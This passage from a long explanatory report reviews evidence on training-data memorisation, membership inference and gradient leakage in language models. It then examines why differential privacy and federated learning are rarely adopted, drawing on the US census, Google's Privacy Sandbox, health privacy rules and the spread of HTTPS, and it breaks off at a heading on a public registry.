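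With no prompt at all, the figure for the largest model, OLMo 3 32B, was 41.4%. Most of that was coding exercises and other code, which aren't secret. But repetition in the training data doesn't explain all of the copying. In one of the smaller models, 6.6% of unprompted outputs contained a long stretch that occurred only once in the training data. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, before the further training that turns a model into a chatbot, so the rates for a chatbot could be higher or lower.

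These results suggest that the people most at risk from a large model trained on web text are those whose details appear on many pages. None of the studies measures how many private facts about real people a current chatbot can repeat, which is the figure that matters most here.

### Why membership inference looked weak

For years, membership inference against large language models worked barely better than guessing. The strongest attacks train many "reference" models on random parts of the data, then check whether the target model's error on a record is closer to the errors of reference models trained on that record or of those that weren't. Training even one large model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers used simpler attacks that looked only at the target's own behaviour. Those attacks easily mistake a simple text for a memorised one. Other studies reported strong results by treating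 older texts as training data and newer texts as unseen, but an attack can pass that test by detecting a text's age rather than whether the model was trained on it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and a billion weights, to test whether earlier attacks had done poorly because they used too little compute. They scored the stronger attack by the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random unseen one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Under realistic conditions, with one pass over the data, it clearly beat guessing but stayed below 0.7, and it scored 0.553 on the largest model. The earlier attacks were therefore weaker than they needed to be, but even a much stronger one had limited success.

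Hayes and colleagues also found that, of the 1,000 records the attack rated most likely to be training data for one model, 713 were. Half of all the records were training data, so the attack raised an observer's confidence about these records from 50% to about 71%. DP with an epsilon of 1 would cap that confidence at 73%. On this evidence, one pass over a huge dataset hides a typical record about as well as a strong guarantee would. But the guarantee would cover every record and every future attack, whereas the 71% is an average for one attack on a small model.

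None of the 713 records was extractable in practice, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A successful membership attack therefore doesn't mean that the model will reveal the record's contents.

### What federated updates give away

A training update can reveal far more than a finished model because it summarises only a few people's data. In a simple layer of a network, one example's gradient contains a scaled copy of the input, and anyone who has the gradient can often work out the scale. When a batch has many examples, their gradients are added together, which makes the inputs harder to separate.

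Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that whole networks also leak training data through their gradients. They recovered images almost pixel for pixel, and text word for word, from the gradients of small batches. In *DAGER* (2024), Ivo Petrov and colleagues recovered batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from the gradients of language models.

These laboratory conditions favour the attacker. Phones usually send the combined result of several training passes, which reveals less about individual examples than a single gradient does. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues found in 2021 that some well-known attacks on images assumed the attacker had information that participants don't normally share. Still, a hospital that trains on a few dozen scans and sends its update to an outside coordinator can't safely assume the scans are hidden.

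The possible harm is severe because the attacker gets the raw data, but few people are in a position to cause it. Federated learning without further protection is seldom worse for users than ordinary training, where the company already holds all the data. However, it may provide less privacy than participants expect. Secure aggregation largely fixes this.

### Two tests of VaultGemma

Two tests of VaultGemma show the same disagreement between averages and extreme cases. *VaultGemma* reports that Google's usual test detected no memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) instead chose passages that a model was likely to have memorised.

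| | Google's test | Test by Diwan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passages | About a million, sampled across the training data | 14,460 that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text |
| Exact copies from VaultGemma | None detected | 7.6% |
| Exact copies from models without DP | Some from every other Gemma model | 10.9% from Gemma 2 2B, 10.7% from Llama 3.2 1B |
| Main weakness | Says little about heavily repeated text | The testers had no access to VaultGemma's training data |

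VaultGemma reproduced none of the million training passages that Google tested. If those passages were a random sample, the average rate of reproduction is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. But the 13 trillion training tokens make 130 billion passages of this length, so VaultGemma could still reproduce up to about 390,000 of them without contradicting Google's result.

Both results fit the guarantee, because it covers one training sequence at a time. If the same passage is in $k$ sequences, the limits for the passage become

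$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee has an epsilon of 2 and a delta of about one in ten billion. For a passage that appears in five training sequences, epsilon rises to 10 and delta to about four in ten million. At 13 sequences, delta exceeds 1, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

The formula also helps estimate how often the reproduced passages occurred in the training data. Diwan and colleagues show VaultGemma completing the second half of a long random code, which no model could guess. If that code had been in only five training sequences, VaultGemma would have had at most about a four in ten million chance of reproducing it. Unless Google's implementation has a flaw, the code was probably in about a dozen sequences or more. That is plausible, since five is only the minimum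 number of copies in the Pile, and Google's sampling could add more.

The second test has other limits. Nobody outside Google can say whether a given passage from the Pile was in VaultGemma's data, or how often. Diwan and colleagues also had no comparison set of unseen passages, so some of the 7.6% may be correct guesses rather than memorised text. Gemma 2 2B is about twice VaultGemma's size, which may explain part of the gap. However, Llama 3.2 1B is close to VaultGemma's size and memorised almost as much as Gemma 2 2B.

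The researchers also asked VaultGemma for contact details of people with common first names. Two of 200 answers matched real people, but the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the model memorised their details.

DP seems to have worked as promised for text that occurs once. It reduced copying of text that occurs many times by perhaps 30%, which gives little protection to someone whose address is on dozens of web pages.

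### What cheaper measures achieve

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces leakage of repeated sequences, which a privacy guarantee for single sequences protects least. Nikhil Kandpal, Eric Wallace and Colin Raffel found in 2022 that models output a sequence that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once.

The best controlled evidence comes from Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*. They added invented biographies to the training data of several models, randomly assigning each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They ran four simple membership attacks and scored them in the same way as Hayes and colleagues. On a model with 8 billion weights and 500 billion tokens of training data, the best attack scored 0.57 for biographies that appeared once, 0.69 for four copies, 0.90 for 16 and 1.0 for 64. Reducing 64 copies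 to one would therefore take the best attack from near-certain detection to close to guessing, with almost no loss in the model's accuracy.

But software that looks for duplicate text misses facts repeated in different words. Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the same biographies, and attackers could still infer the personal details. When the attacker knew only a person's name, the larger of these models leaked more than a model trained on many exact copies.

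Two other measures cost large developers almost nothing. One is to train on a bigger dataset, which dilutes each person's data. The same number of copies was memorised less strongly in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion. The other is to put personal data early in training. When Wei and colleagues added the biographies only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. Removing information after training worked less well, and all three methods they tried also damaged the model's knowledge of similar texts.

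The evidence for filtering out personal details is weaker. Google filtered some personal information from the first Gemma's training data, but the model still memorised some potentially personal text. Google used the same prevention methods for Gemma 2, so that model's lower memorisation rate probably came from other changes. Filters are worth having for account numbers and similar details, but Google's results don't show how much they reduce memorisation.

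### Fine-tuning on small private datasets

Leakage is worst when a company fine-tunes a model on a small set of private records, because most of the conditions that protect web text are missing. Each record makes up a larger share of a small dataset. The model also often goes through the data several times, and Hayes and colleagues found that ten passes instead of one raised the attack's score from 0.573 to 0.797. Finally, the model sees the private records last, and Wei and colleagues found that models memorise most when they see the data late in training.

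Companies usually fine-tune a public model, so an attacker can also compare its behaviour before and after fine-tuning. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports an attack of this kind that detected 66.3% of the training records in GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, while wrongly flagging 1% of other records. An earlier attack detected 17.5% under the same conditions, so a company that had tested only with the older method would have badly underestimated the leak. The attack in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) also outperformed earlier attacks that need only the model's answers, on several models and three tasks.

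Suppose an attacker has the records of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were in a clinic's training data. At those rates, the attack would flag 66 of the clinic's patients and 99 other people. A flagged person would have a 40% chance of being a patient, up from 1%. A model with an epsilon below about 4.2 could not leak this much, because differential privacy caps the ratio between the rates at which the attack flags patients and other people.

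Wikipedia text isn't medical data and GPT-2 is an old, small model, so the rates for a real clinic could differ a lot. The attacker must also already have the records, or something close to them. Even so, this is the strongest evidence that unprotected models expose people. DP also reduces accuracy most in this setting.

### What would settle the point

The most useful experiment would repeat the work of Wei and colleagues on a commercial model. The developer would add the details of invented people to the training data, some once and some in several different wordings, and keep a matching set out of it. After applying its normal duplicate removal and filters, it would train the model and let outsiders attack it with the strongest known methods. The results should cover the most exposed people as well as the average. Wei and colleagues trained on at most 500 billion tokens, while Meta trained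 Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so nobody knows how well their results apply at that scale.

If attackers did no better than guessing, even on the most exposed of the invented people, it would be hard to fault companies for pretraining without differential privacy. But a chatbot trained on a hundred million private conversations could reveal something from about 100,000 of them if attackers could extract even one secret in 1,000 with a realistic number of attempts.

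For fine-tuning, the equivalent test would use realistic customer records to compare a model trained with DP, one trained with only the cheaper measures, and one with no protection. Only developers can run this test on their commercial models, because outsiders can't add anything to the training data. It would require little beyond the training they already do.

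## Disputed point: whether better tools or outside pressure increases use

If privacy-preserving machine learning is rarely deployed mainly because it is difficult, use should rise when the software improves. If the main obstacle is weak incentives, use should rise only when a law, a regulator or a customer demands protection or pays for it. Several events since about 2018 allow a rough test, though most concern statistics or advertising reports, where organisations have used differential privacy far more than in training models.

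### Free libraries and the deployments that followed

Most of the main free libraries appeared between 2019 and 2022. In 2019 Google released TensorFlow Privacy for training with differential privacy and TensorFlow Federated for federated learning, and IBM released DiffPrivLib. Facebook's Opacus and the federated learning package Flower followed in 2020, NVIDIA's FLARE in 2021 and Tumult Analytics in 2022. If missing software had been the main obstacle, new deployments should have become more frequent from about 2021.

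Khavkin and Toch's table shows no rise in use as tools improved. But two thirds of its entries belong to five companies that employ their own differential privacy researchers and wrote much of the free software. Google tried federated learning on its keyboard two years before it published TensorFlow Federated. Free libraries could have helped mainly other organizations, which account for about 14 entries. Roughly ten of those belong to governments or non-profits, so the table includes hardly any other companies.

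The table is weak evidence against the view that better tools increase use, because it omits unannounced deployments and doesn't show who used a free library. Gboard's slow progress also suggests that a company that started using Opacus in 2020 might still be working on its first product.

Figures on library use are no better, because download counts include students and automated tests that fetch the software again on every run. Problem reports at least come from people who tried the software. Excluding PySyft, the reports that Mahankali and Hallett counted come to only about two a week across four DP libraries. That suggests a small community, although good software also generates few complaints.

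In *Five stages of accepting provably robust anonymization*, a talk from April 2024, Desfontaines recalled once expecting the whole industry to switch to DP "any day now" and admitted that the change had been much slower. Desfontaines had a commercial interest in better tools, having joined Tumult Labs, the company behind Tumult Analytics. Desfontaines blamed the existing tools, which demand many new concepts, handle little beyond counts and sums, and often still require an expert. But Desfontaines also acknowledged that criminals are rarely known to re-identify people from published data. Regulators are still explaining to companies that scrambling people's names isn't anonymisation, so a company that does something reasonable has little to fear from either.

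Those who blame low use on difficulty can always reply that the tools weren't good enough yet, and the usability tests give that reply some support. The free libraries therefore show that free software wasn't enough to bring wide use, but not whether easy software would have been.

### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy because federal law requires it to keep people's answers confidential. From 1990 to 2010 it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges details between records at random before the tables are calculated. Bureau staff then tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the published 2010 tables.

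The method treats every published figure as an equation. Suppose a block has three residents, and the tables give an average age of 30, a median age of 28, and an average age of 25 for the two women. All three ages add up to 90 and the women's ages to 50, so the man is 40. The median is 28, so one woman is 28 and the other is 22. The attacker then looks in a list with names, such as a voter register, for a 40-year-old man on that block. If the tables also reveal his race, the attacker has learned something the register may not contain.

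Desfontaines reports that the attack was far easier and more successful than expected. Critics questioned how to measure its success. On a block where everyone is white, for example, guessing a resident's race correctly doesn't show that the attack worked. Others doubted that people's age or race was worth protecting. Os Keyes and Abraham Flaxman answered this doubt with simulated data modelled on the Bureau's releases. They reconstructed records from two years and looked for people whose recorded sex had changed. With the protections the Bureau used in 2010, they could identify 605 transgender children.

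The Bureau compared several replacements. According to Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, it chose DP because DP kept the statistics more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack. Desfontaines is a committed advocate of DP, but this explanation doesn't rely on DP's mathematical appeal.

Outside pressure clearly mattered here, but the same law had applied throughout the 20 years of swapping. The Bureau now had evidence that its old protection failed, staff who could build the new system, and a chief scientist, John Abowd, who led the change. An organisation with the same duty but neither the evidence nor the staff might well have continued swapping. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes the US national accounts and has its own confidentiality duty, had only researched noise by 2026. It describes itself as having been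 "poised to go that route".

### The backlash and the order of June 2026

Adding noise made the census figures less accurate, which angered many data users. Noise matters most for small places, since an error of five people is trivial in a state but serious in a village. Early tests on the data that states use to draw voting districts raised fears that the figures would be unusable. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the new method, but the case was dropped, and states drew their maps with the noisy data. In 2025 America First Legal, a group co-founded by President Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, also sued. It wanted new census results, although the state population totals contained no noise. Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) describes these events.

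Some users had also lost the ability to build individual-level records from census tables, which they were never supposed to be able to do. Desfontaines quotes a state demographer who said that people could do this with earlier tables and that it was "just a pain in the neck".

On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees both agencies, banned noise from all their new statistical products. Its order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), makes coarsening (publishing less detail through rounding, ranges or larger groups) the preferred method. The agencies may withhold a figure only as a last resort. The order lists accurate and objective information as a "primary objective" and leaves the confidentiality laws in force.

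The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that swapping and synthetic data also count as noise, so the ban covers the method used from 1990 to 2010 as well as DP. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Barry Johnson and Claire McKay Bowen argue that the ban takes the agencies back towards the standards of the 1980 census, which the Bureau has called insufficient.

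Suppose that seven people over 85 live in a district. The methods would treat that figure in different ways.

| Method | What the Bureau might publish | What a reader can tell | Status since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, as in DP | 9 | That the figure is probably off, and by roughly how much | Banned |
| Swapping | 6, because one person's details moved to another district | Nothing, since the figure looks exact | Banned |
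| Coarsening | "0 to 20" | Exactly how much detail is missing | Preferred |
| Random rounding to a multiple of ten | 10 with a probability of 70%, otherwise 0 | That the figure is rounded | Allowed after a review of each product, but not for the 2030 census |
| Suppression | A blank | That the Bureau withheld the figure | Last resort |

Random rounding changes figures by chance, as noise does, and may change this figure by more than the noise did. The approval of random rounding suggests that the distinction between permitted and banned methods is partly a matter of definition.

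A Commerce spokesperson said that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but didn't respond when NPR asked for examples. The Bureau's leaders made a better argument for the order at a statistics conference in August. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* that they presented the balance between accuracy and confidentiality as a policy decision. Hart, who runs the Data Foundation, a research group, added that Bureau staff had long presented the choice of epsilon as technical when it was really a judgement about acceptable risk. This complaint is fair and applies to companies too, but it supports letting accountable officials choose epsilon, whereas the order takes away the method.

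Critics mainly argue that banning a method does not resolve the conflict between detail and confidentiality. PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), issued with four other associations of researchers and data users, predicted less privacy, less usable data, or both. Abowd said coarsening was guaranteed to reduce detail drastically, and expected most mapmakers to find the resulting data unusable. Beth Jarosz of the Association of Public Data Users pointed to counties with only a couple of hundred people, for which the Bureau might not be able to publish data at all. Jarosz also objected that the department had issued the order with little explanation and without consulting outside experts.

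### Why visible noise gets the blame

Swapping also put errors into the census tables, but the Bureau kept the details of its swapping secret, so users couldn't measure them. DP's guarantee holds even if everyone knows exactly how the noise was drawn, so the Bureau could say how large the errors were likely to be. In Desfontaines' account, the figures became less accurate and their errors became impossible to ignore. Nobody can say how much of the anger came from the lost accuracy and how much from the errors being visible.

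The order's defenders also appeal to visibility, and argued at the conference that users can see the effects of coarsening and suppression and allow for them. Both sides have a point, because users of noisy data know the typical error but not the error in a particular figure, while a range shows its own uncertainty.

All this concerns statistics, and the order doesn't restrict how anyone trains a model. Trained models would probably cause less of this kind of anger, because users have no exact count to compare them with. But companies could be similarly penalised for openness. If a company announces an epsilon of 8, experts can point out how weak that is, but they have no such number to criticise if it trains without DP.

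### What has happened since the order

The first visible effect was a delay in August 2026, when the Census Bureau paused the yearly release of the American Community Survey, its main survey of social and economic conditions, while it looked for methods that complied. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, called the delay a direct result of the order. The Census Bureau (2026) published the figures on 29 October. An analysis shared by Census State Data Centers (2026), a network that helps the public use census data, described them as the survey's first release since the new policy took effect.

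That release is a mild test because its main tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, where confidentiality is easiest to protect. The survey's five-year estimates are a harder test because they cover areas as small as neighbourhoods. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working towards releasing the next set in January 2027, the same month as the previous edition. Even those won't be a full test, because the survey's transition, which the Bureau plans to complete by 2029, will still be under way.

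So far the worst predictions haven't come true. The Bureau's leaders said in August that they weren't discontinuing any products because of the order, although Michael Hawes, who chaired the session, also said, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." BEA switched to rounding and grouping and reports that this lets it publish more data. This supports the order, but BEA never introduced noise, so it seems to be comparing the new method with its own earlier one.

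Noise also remains in use where someone outside the department requires it. The Bureau's statistics on jobs and employers use state unemployment insurance records, and about a dozen of the state agreements call for added noise. The Bureau will keep adding it until the states agree to change the terms. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish trial data in 2027 and make decisions in 2028. A new administration could still revoke the order before the count.

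The census case therefore supports the view that outside pressure decides whether an organisation uses DP, but that pressure can be for or against it. A confidentiality duty doesn't ensure that an agency keeps using a particular method, since the same laws applied to the swapped tables of 2010, the noisy ones of 2020 and the coarsened ones of 2026.

### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Google's Privacy Sandbox tested what happens when a dominant company gives everyone free tools but doesn't require their use. Advertising companies track people across the web with third-party cookies, small files that a company can read on every site that carries its content. Google announced in 2019 that it would develop replacements in Chrome, and it planned to remove the cookies from the browser.

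One replacement, Attribution Reporting, measured whether advertisements worked. If someone clicked on an advertisement for shoes and later bought a pair, the browser connected the two events on the person's device and sent only limited, noisy reports. Another, Private Aggregation, produced combined statistics across many people. Researchers showed that the reports from both could satisfy DP. Other parts of the Sandbox used different methods, such as letting the browser choose a few broad interests to share. None of this trained a model with DP, so it is evidence only about measurement.

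Google's Privacy Sandbox tools became generally available in 2023 and 2024, but Chrome kept third-party cookies. In July 2024 Google dropped its plan to remove the cookies and proposed letting users choose instead. In April 2025 it dropped that proposal too. On 17 October 2025, in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, Chavez (2025), the Google vice president in charge, announced that the company would retire ten technologies, including Attribution Reporting and Private Aggregation. Chavez cited feedback about their expected value and their "low levels of adoption".

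Outside measurements also show that few companies used the Privacy Sandbox tools. For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026), Grib, Verna and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. Google had approved 265 organisations to use the more sensitive tools by early 2026, but only 50 of them used any part of the Sandbox in the first week of the study, and 41 in the last. Attribution Reporting still ran on about a fifth of the sites where the crawler accepted cookies, but the auction tool, Protected Audience, fell from about 8% to under 1%. Google's own advertising platform was the top user in the first week, but by January it had stopped using all but one feature.

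But low use was partly a result of Google's own decisions. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2025), concluded that the tools added little value while advertisers still had cookies. Advertising companies had little reason to rebuild their systems around noisy reports when exact tracking was still available.

Use seems to have been higher under a deadline and to have fallen once the deadline disappeared, which fits this reading. Grib and colleagues cite measurements from the testing phases, when Google still planned to remove the cookies, that found the auction tool on up to a quarter of sites and the tool that shared users' interests on 30% to 40%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different methods and Google's own domains started the vast majority of the auctions. Grib and colleagues also began measuring after both of Google's reversals, so their data can't show what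 would have happened if Google had removed the cookies.

Poor quality alone could also explain why publishers rejected the Sandbox. In the CMA's assessment of test results, publishers who used the tools in place of cookies earned materially less. A company might reject DP training for a similar reason, because it makes a model less accurate. But publishers could still use cookies, and if cookies had been removed, even a worse tool might have been better than none.

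Google's reason for keeping the cookies is less clear than its reason for retiring the tools, but regulators may have influenced it. The CMA had supervised the project since February 2022 because it feared that removing cookies would weaken Google's rivals while Google kept its own ability to track users. The UK's privacy regulator wanted the cookies removed, and AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants Updated Privacy Sandbox Commitments From Google By Next Month* quotes its deputy commissioner as "disappointed" that Google had changed its plans. A company that controls a platform can force its users to adopt protection, but competition law may make that risky if the protection also favours the company.

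One part of the Sandbox, CHIPS, did spread to about half of the sites. It gives a company a separate cookie for each site, so the company can't use that cookie to follow someone from one site to another. Developers only have to add one word to the cookie's settings, which somewhat supports the difficulty explanation. However, CHIPS also adds no noise and reduces accuracy little for services such as login buttons and shopping carts. About three quarters of the sites still used ordinary third-party cookies that last beyond one visit, so many companies adopted the protective kind without giving up the other.

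Chavez wrote that Google would still work with other browser makers on a shared standard for private advertising measurement. Companies that want to measure advertising in several browsers would have more reason to adopt a shared standard than one company's tool, but little reason to give up cookies in Chrome.

### Health privacy rules and federated learning

The law often prevents hospitals from pooling their records, which pushes them towards federated learning, but this pressure is weaker than their use as the standard example suggests. HIPAA, the main US health privacy rule, lets a hospital share records for research without patients' permission once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and phone numbers. Under a signed agreement, it can also share records with fewer identifiers removed. Two American hospitals that want to train a joint model can therefore often pool their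 scans, which is simpler than running a federated system.

The EU protects health data more strictly, but its newest law, the European Health Data Space regulation adopted in 2025, relies on secure computing environments. Approved researchers will analyse records inside them and may take out only results that contain no personal data. Most of these provisions apply from 2029. They could reduce demand for FL, since researchers will access the records inside these environments. They could also increase demand for DP, because someone will have to decide whether a model trained there contains personal data.

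Timing can't settle whether privacy rules increase use, since HIPAA's privacy rule took effect more than a decade before federated learning got its name. But if the rules strongly encouraged use, health care should have many federated systems in routine use by now, and most published projects have stopped at the research stage. The best example of rules increasing use is the brain-tumour project FeTS, since pooling scans from its 71 sites would have required agreements under many different laws. However, research funding and the scarcity of such scans at any one hospital could explain its success equally well. The people Kuo and colleagues interviewed also often found that contracts and a trusted coordinator satisfied the partners.

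## What could make protective training the default

Web encryption started out as rare as protective training is now and became the default within about five years. HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website so that nobody on the network in between can read or alter it. In 2015, 30% to 45% of pages opened in Chrome used HTTPS. By about 2020 the share was 95% to 99%, according to *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025).

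### How encryption became normal on the web

Before 2015, most site owners who wanted HTTPS had to buy a certificate, a file that proves an encryption key belongs to a particular site. They then had to install it and remember to renew it. The price put many off, but the difficulty of installation was an even bigger barrier, according to the digital rights group EFF.

Let's Encrypt removed both barriers by giving certificates away and providing software that requests and renews them automatically. The nonprofit that runs it, the Internet Security Research Group (2025), issued the first certificate in September 2015 with backing from Mozilla, EFF, Cisco, Akamai and IdenTrust. IdenTrust, an established certificate company, also vouched for the new certificates so that existing browsers would accept them. By September 2018 Let's Encrypt was issuing a million certificates a day, partly because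 Squarespace and Shopify, which host websites for other businesses, had built it into their services so that their customers could get encryption without handling a certificate.

Google also put pressure on site owners to encrypt. In 2014 it announced that its search engine would favour encrypted sites, which gave owners a strong incentive to switch, according to W3Techs' *50% of the websites now redirect their traffic to https encrypted pages*. In July 2018 Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not Secure", and since October 2026 it has asked users for permission before opening an unencrypted public site. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) explains that people often overlook the label, which appears only after the connection has exposed their data.

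The free certificates, the search ranking and the labels all arrived within four years, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The few percent of traffic that stayed unencrypted is more informative. Thompson and colleagues contacted the companies responsible for most of it and found that for many of them, switching wasn't especially hard, but nobody had given it any attention. Some organisations seem not to adopt even a free and easy tool until someone pushes them.

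### Messaging, where one company decided for everyone

In April 2016 WhatsApp finished turning on end-to-end encryption for its more than one billion users. Only the phones of the people in a conversation can decrypt the messages, so WhatsApp can't read them. WhatsApp controlled the software at both ends of every conversation, and users didn't have to choose a setting or even know about the change.

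Facebook Messenger, which belongs to the same company as WhatsApp, added end-to-end encryption in 2016 as an option users had to turn on for each chat. It began making encryption the default only in December 2023, after rebuilding many features that had relied on its servers being able to read messages. The necessary cryptography was available to both apps in 2016, but Messenger took longer because the company had to change more of the product.

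Gboard's position is similar to WhatsApp's. Google controls the keyboard on the phone and the server that trains the model, so it could add differential privacy (DP) for everyone without asking users to do anything.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Encrypting a web page doesn't change what the user sees and takes very little extra computing. Differential privacy (DP) usually makes the product worse because it adds noise. Federated learning (FL) and secure aggregation add no noise, so they are closer to encryption in this respect.

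A browser can check a site's encryption in a fraction of a second and refuse to connect. Outsiders can't see whether noise was added during a model's training, so a warning about unprotected models would depend on someone vouching for the training. The warning would also appear on almost every model. Google waited until unencrypted pages were rare before making Chrome ask users for permission to load them. In its trial, half of users saw less than one warning a week.

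Finally, site owners don't have to choose how much encryption to use, but DP developers have to choose epsilon, delta and the privacy unit. Someone would have to make those choices in any attempt to copy the success of HTTPS.

### Six possible levers

| Lever | Who would pay | Which explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Protection switched on by default in common training tools | Toolmakers for the engineering, their customers in computing and accuracy | Too hard to use |
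| A rule that models trained to a stated standard count as anonymous | Companies that meet the standard, and the people in the data if it is too lax | Companies gain little |
| Standards that buyers can put in contracts | Suppliers, and then buyers through higher prices | Companies gain little; too hard to use |
| A public registry of deployments | Companies, in staff time and legal risk, and whoever hosts it | Companies gain little; too hard to use |
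| Access to closed data in exchange for protection | Developers in accuracy, and the data's holder for supervision | Companies gain little |
| Public money for computing and shared FL systems | Taxpayers | Too costly |

None of these changes helps where DP is the wrong protection, though requiring that DP cover all of a person's data, rather than each record separately, would address one of the critics' objections.

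### Protection switched on by default

A training tool could apply differential privacy unless the developer turns it off. The tool would then handle the sampling, clipping and accounting that developers easily get wrong, and many developers would leave it on.

Most of the software already exists, including DPTrainer and Google's JAX-Privacy. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) presents JAX-Privacy, which Google had used for VaultGemma, as a way for companies to fine-tune Gemma models on their own data in the cloud. But developers still have to find and choose such software themselves. Cloud companies that fine-tune models for customers could do what Squarespace and Shopify did and build the protection in.

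A fine-tuning service, like the libraries, usually has no record of which examples concern the same person. It could report an epsilon only if the customer supplies a column that identifies the person each example concerns.

Protective training is harder to make the default for small datasets, because the noise it adds reduces accuracy most there. Customers with little data would get bad models and switch the protection off. A service could apply the default only to large datasets, but models trained on small datasets tend to leak the most about their data.

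A customer who tries two services will notice that one model is more accurate, but not that the other is more private. Each service therefore has a reason not to adopt protective training first, unless regulators or big customers push all of them at once. The low use of Google's Privacy Sandbox suggests that many companies will keep the old method for as long as they can.

### A rule that protected models count as anonymous

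European regulators could announce that a model trained to a stated standard is anonymous, and therefore outside the EU's data protection law. In the earlier illustrative example, protection would have been a good investment if approval were certain, but doubt about whether a regulator would agree made it a bad one.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation come close to the idea behind DP. One way to test whether a dataset or model reveals something about John Smith is to produce it twice, once from the original data and once with everything about him removed. If someone can draw the conclusion about him only from the first version, the result relates to him and may be personal data. If the conclusion follows equally well from both, it comes from the population at large and doesn't count against the developer. A bank that learns from old loans which kinds of borrower tend to default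 may apply this to a new applicant, and the old data can still be anonymous. DP permits the same kind of inference.

Epsilon limits how much a model trained with a person's records can differ from one trained without them. Suppose an attack on the model concludes that John has diabetes 90% of the time when his records were in the training data. Leaving delta aside, an epsilon of 1 guarantees that the attack would reach the same conclusion at least 73% of the time if his records were left out. An epsilon of 8 would allow that figure to drop to 0.03%, so almost everything the attacker learned could have come from John's own records. Regulators could set a maximum epsilon by deciding how large a difference they would tolerate.

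The draft also treats a dataset as anonymous only if the protection works for every person in it, as a DP guarantee does. The EDPB advises organisations to reassess anonymised data periodically and expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper. A company that relies on attack tests would therefore have to keep repeating them.

However, the draft sets no maximum epsilon. According to the commentary *Anonymisation After SRB*, the draft also lacks advice on when to use DP and a ready-made way for AI developers to demonstrate compliance. The Board expects to judge many cases individually, because the outcome depends on who has the data and what else they know. A fixed limit would give companies certainty but lead to wrong decisions in some cases.

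The EDPB's comparison is also stricter than most DP guarantees. It removes "all data relating to John Smith", which in a collection of emails would include what his colleagues wrote about him. A user-level guarantee doesn't cover what other people write about a user, so a keyboard model with a small epsilon could still fail the test.

### Standards that buyers can use

Buyers can't demand protection from a supplier unless they can describe what they want. NIST tried to supply a vocabulary with Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, publishing a draft in December 2023 and the final version in March 2025. NIST (2025) says the final version also applies to machine learning. It says a lack of standards can make differential privacy harder to use and adopt, for example when a software vendor promises that nobody could ever re-identify a person.

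The draft by NIST (2023) presents a privacy guarantee as a pyramid, with epsilon and the privacy unit at the top. Below them are the software's correctness and security, and side channels, which leak information through things like a program's running time. At the base are the rules on who can reach the raw data, the assumptions about attackers, and the way the organisation collects data. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so even the best epsilon gives no protection if a hacker steals the raw data.

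The draft describes an epsilon of 1 or less as conservative and likely to provide strong protection in most cases, and it cautions that the guarantee may mean little at larger values. It recommends protecting everything a person contributed as the safest default, and suggests that the choice of what to protect matters more in many ways than epsilon.

A hospital group could write a contract clause that requires a differential privacy guarantee for each patient and states the epsilon, the delta and the software. Certification would make this easier, because a buyer could look for a certificate without understanding the mathematics. NIST called its draft guidance on differential privacy a first step towards standards that would allow certification.

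The publication isn't yet such a standard because it contains no pass-or-fail requirements. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote it, said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness." Certifying a library wouldn't be enough, since a developer can use a sound library incorrectly. An auditor would need evidence that the right program ran on the right data. Google's new system for Gboard, which uses trusted hardware and a public log of programs, could supply some of that evidence.

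Procurement also works only when the buyer has a reason to protect the people in the data. A bank that pays a supplier to fine-tune a model on its customers' data has a reason to ask for a privacy guarantee, because a leak would hurt the bank. It has little reason to pay extra to protect strangers whose web pages were used to train the base model.

Political support in the US is also uncertain. NIST wrote the guidelines under a 2023 presidential order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, which banned adding noise to its own statistics in June 2026.

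### A public registry

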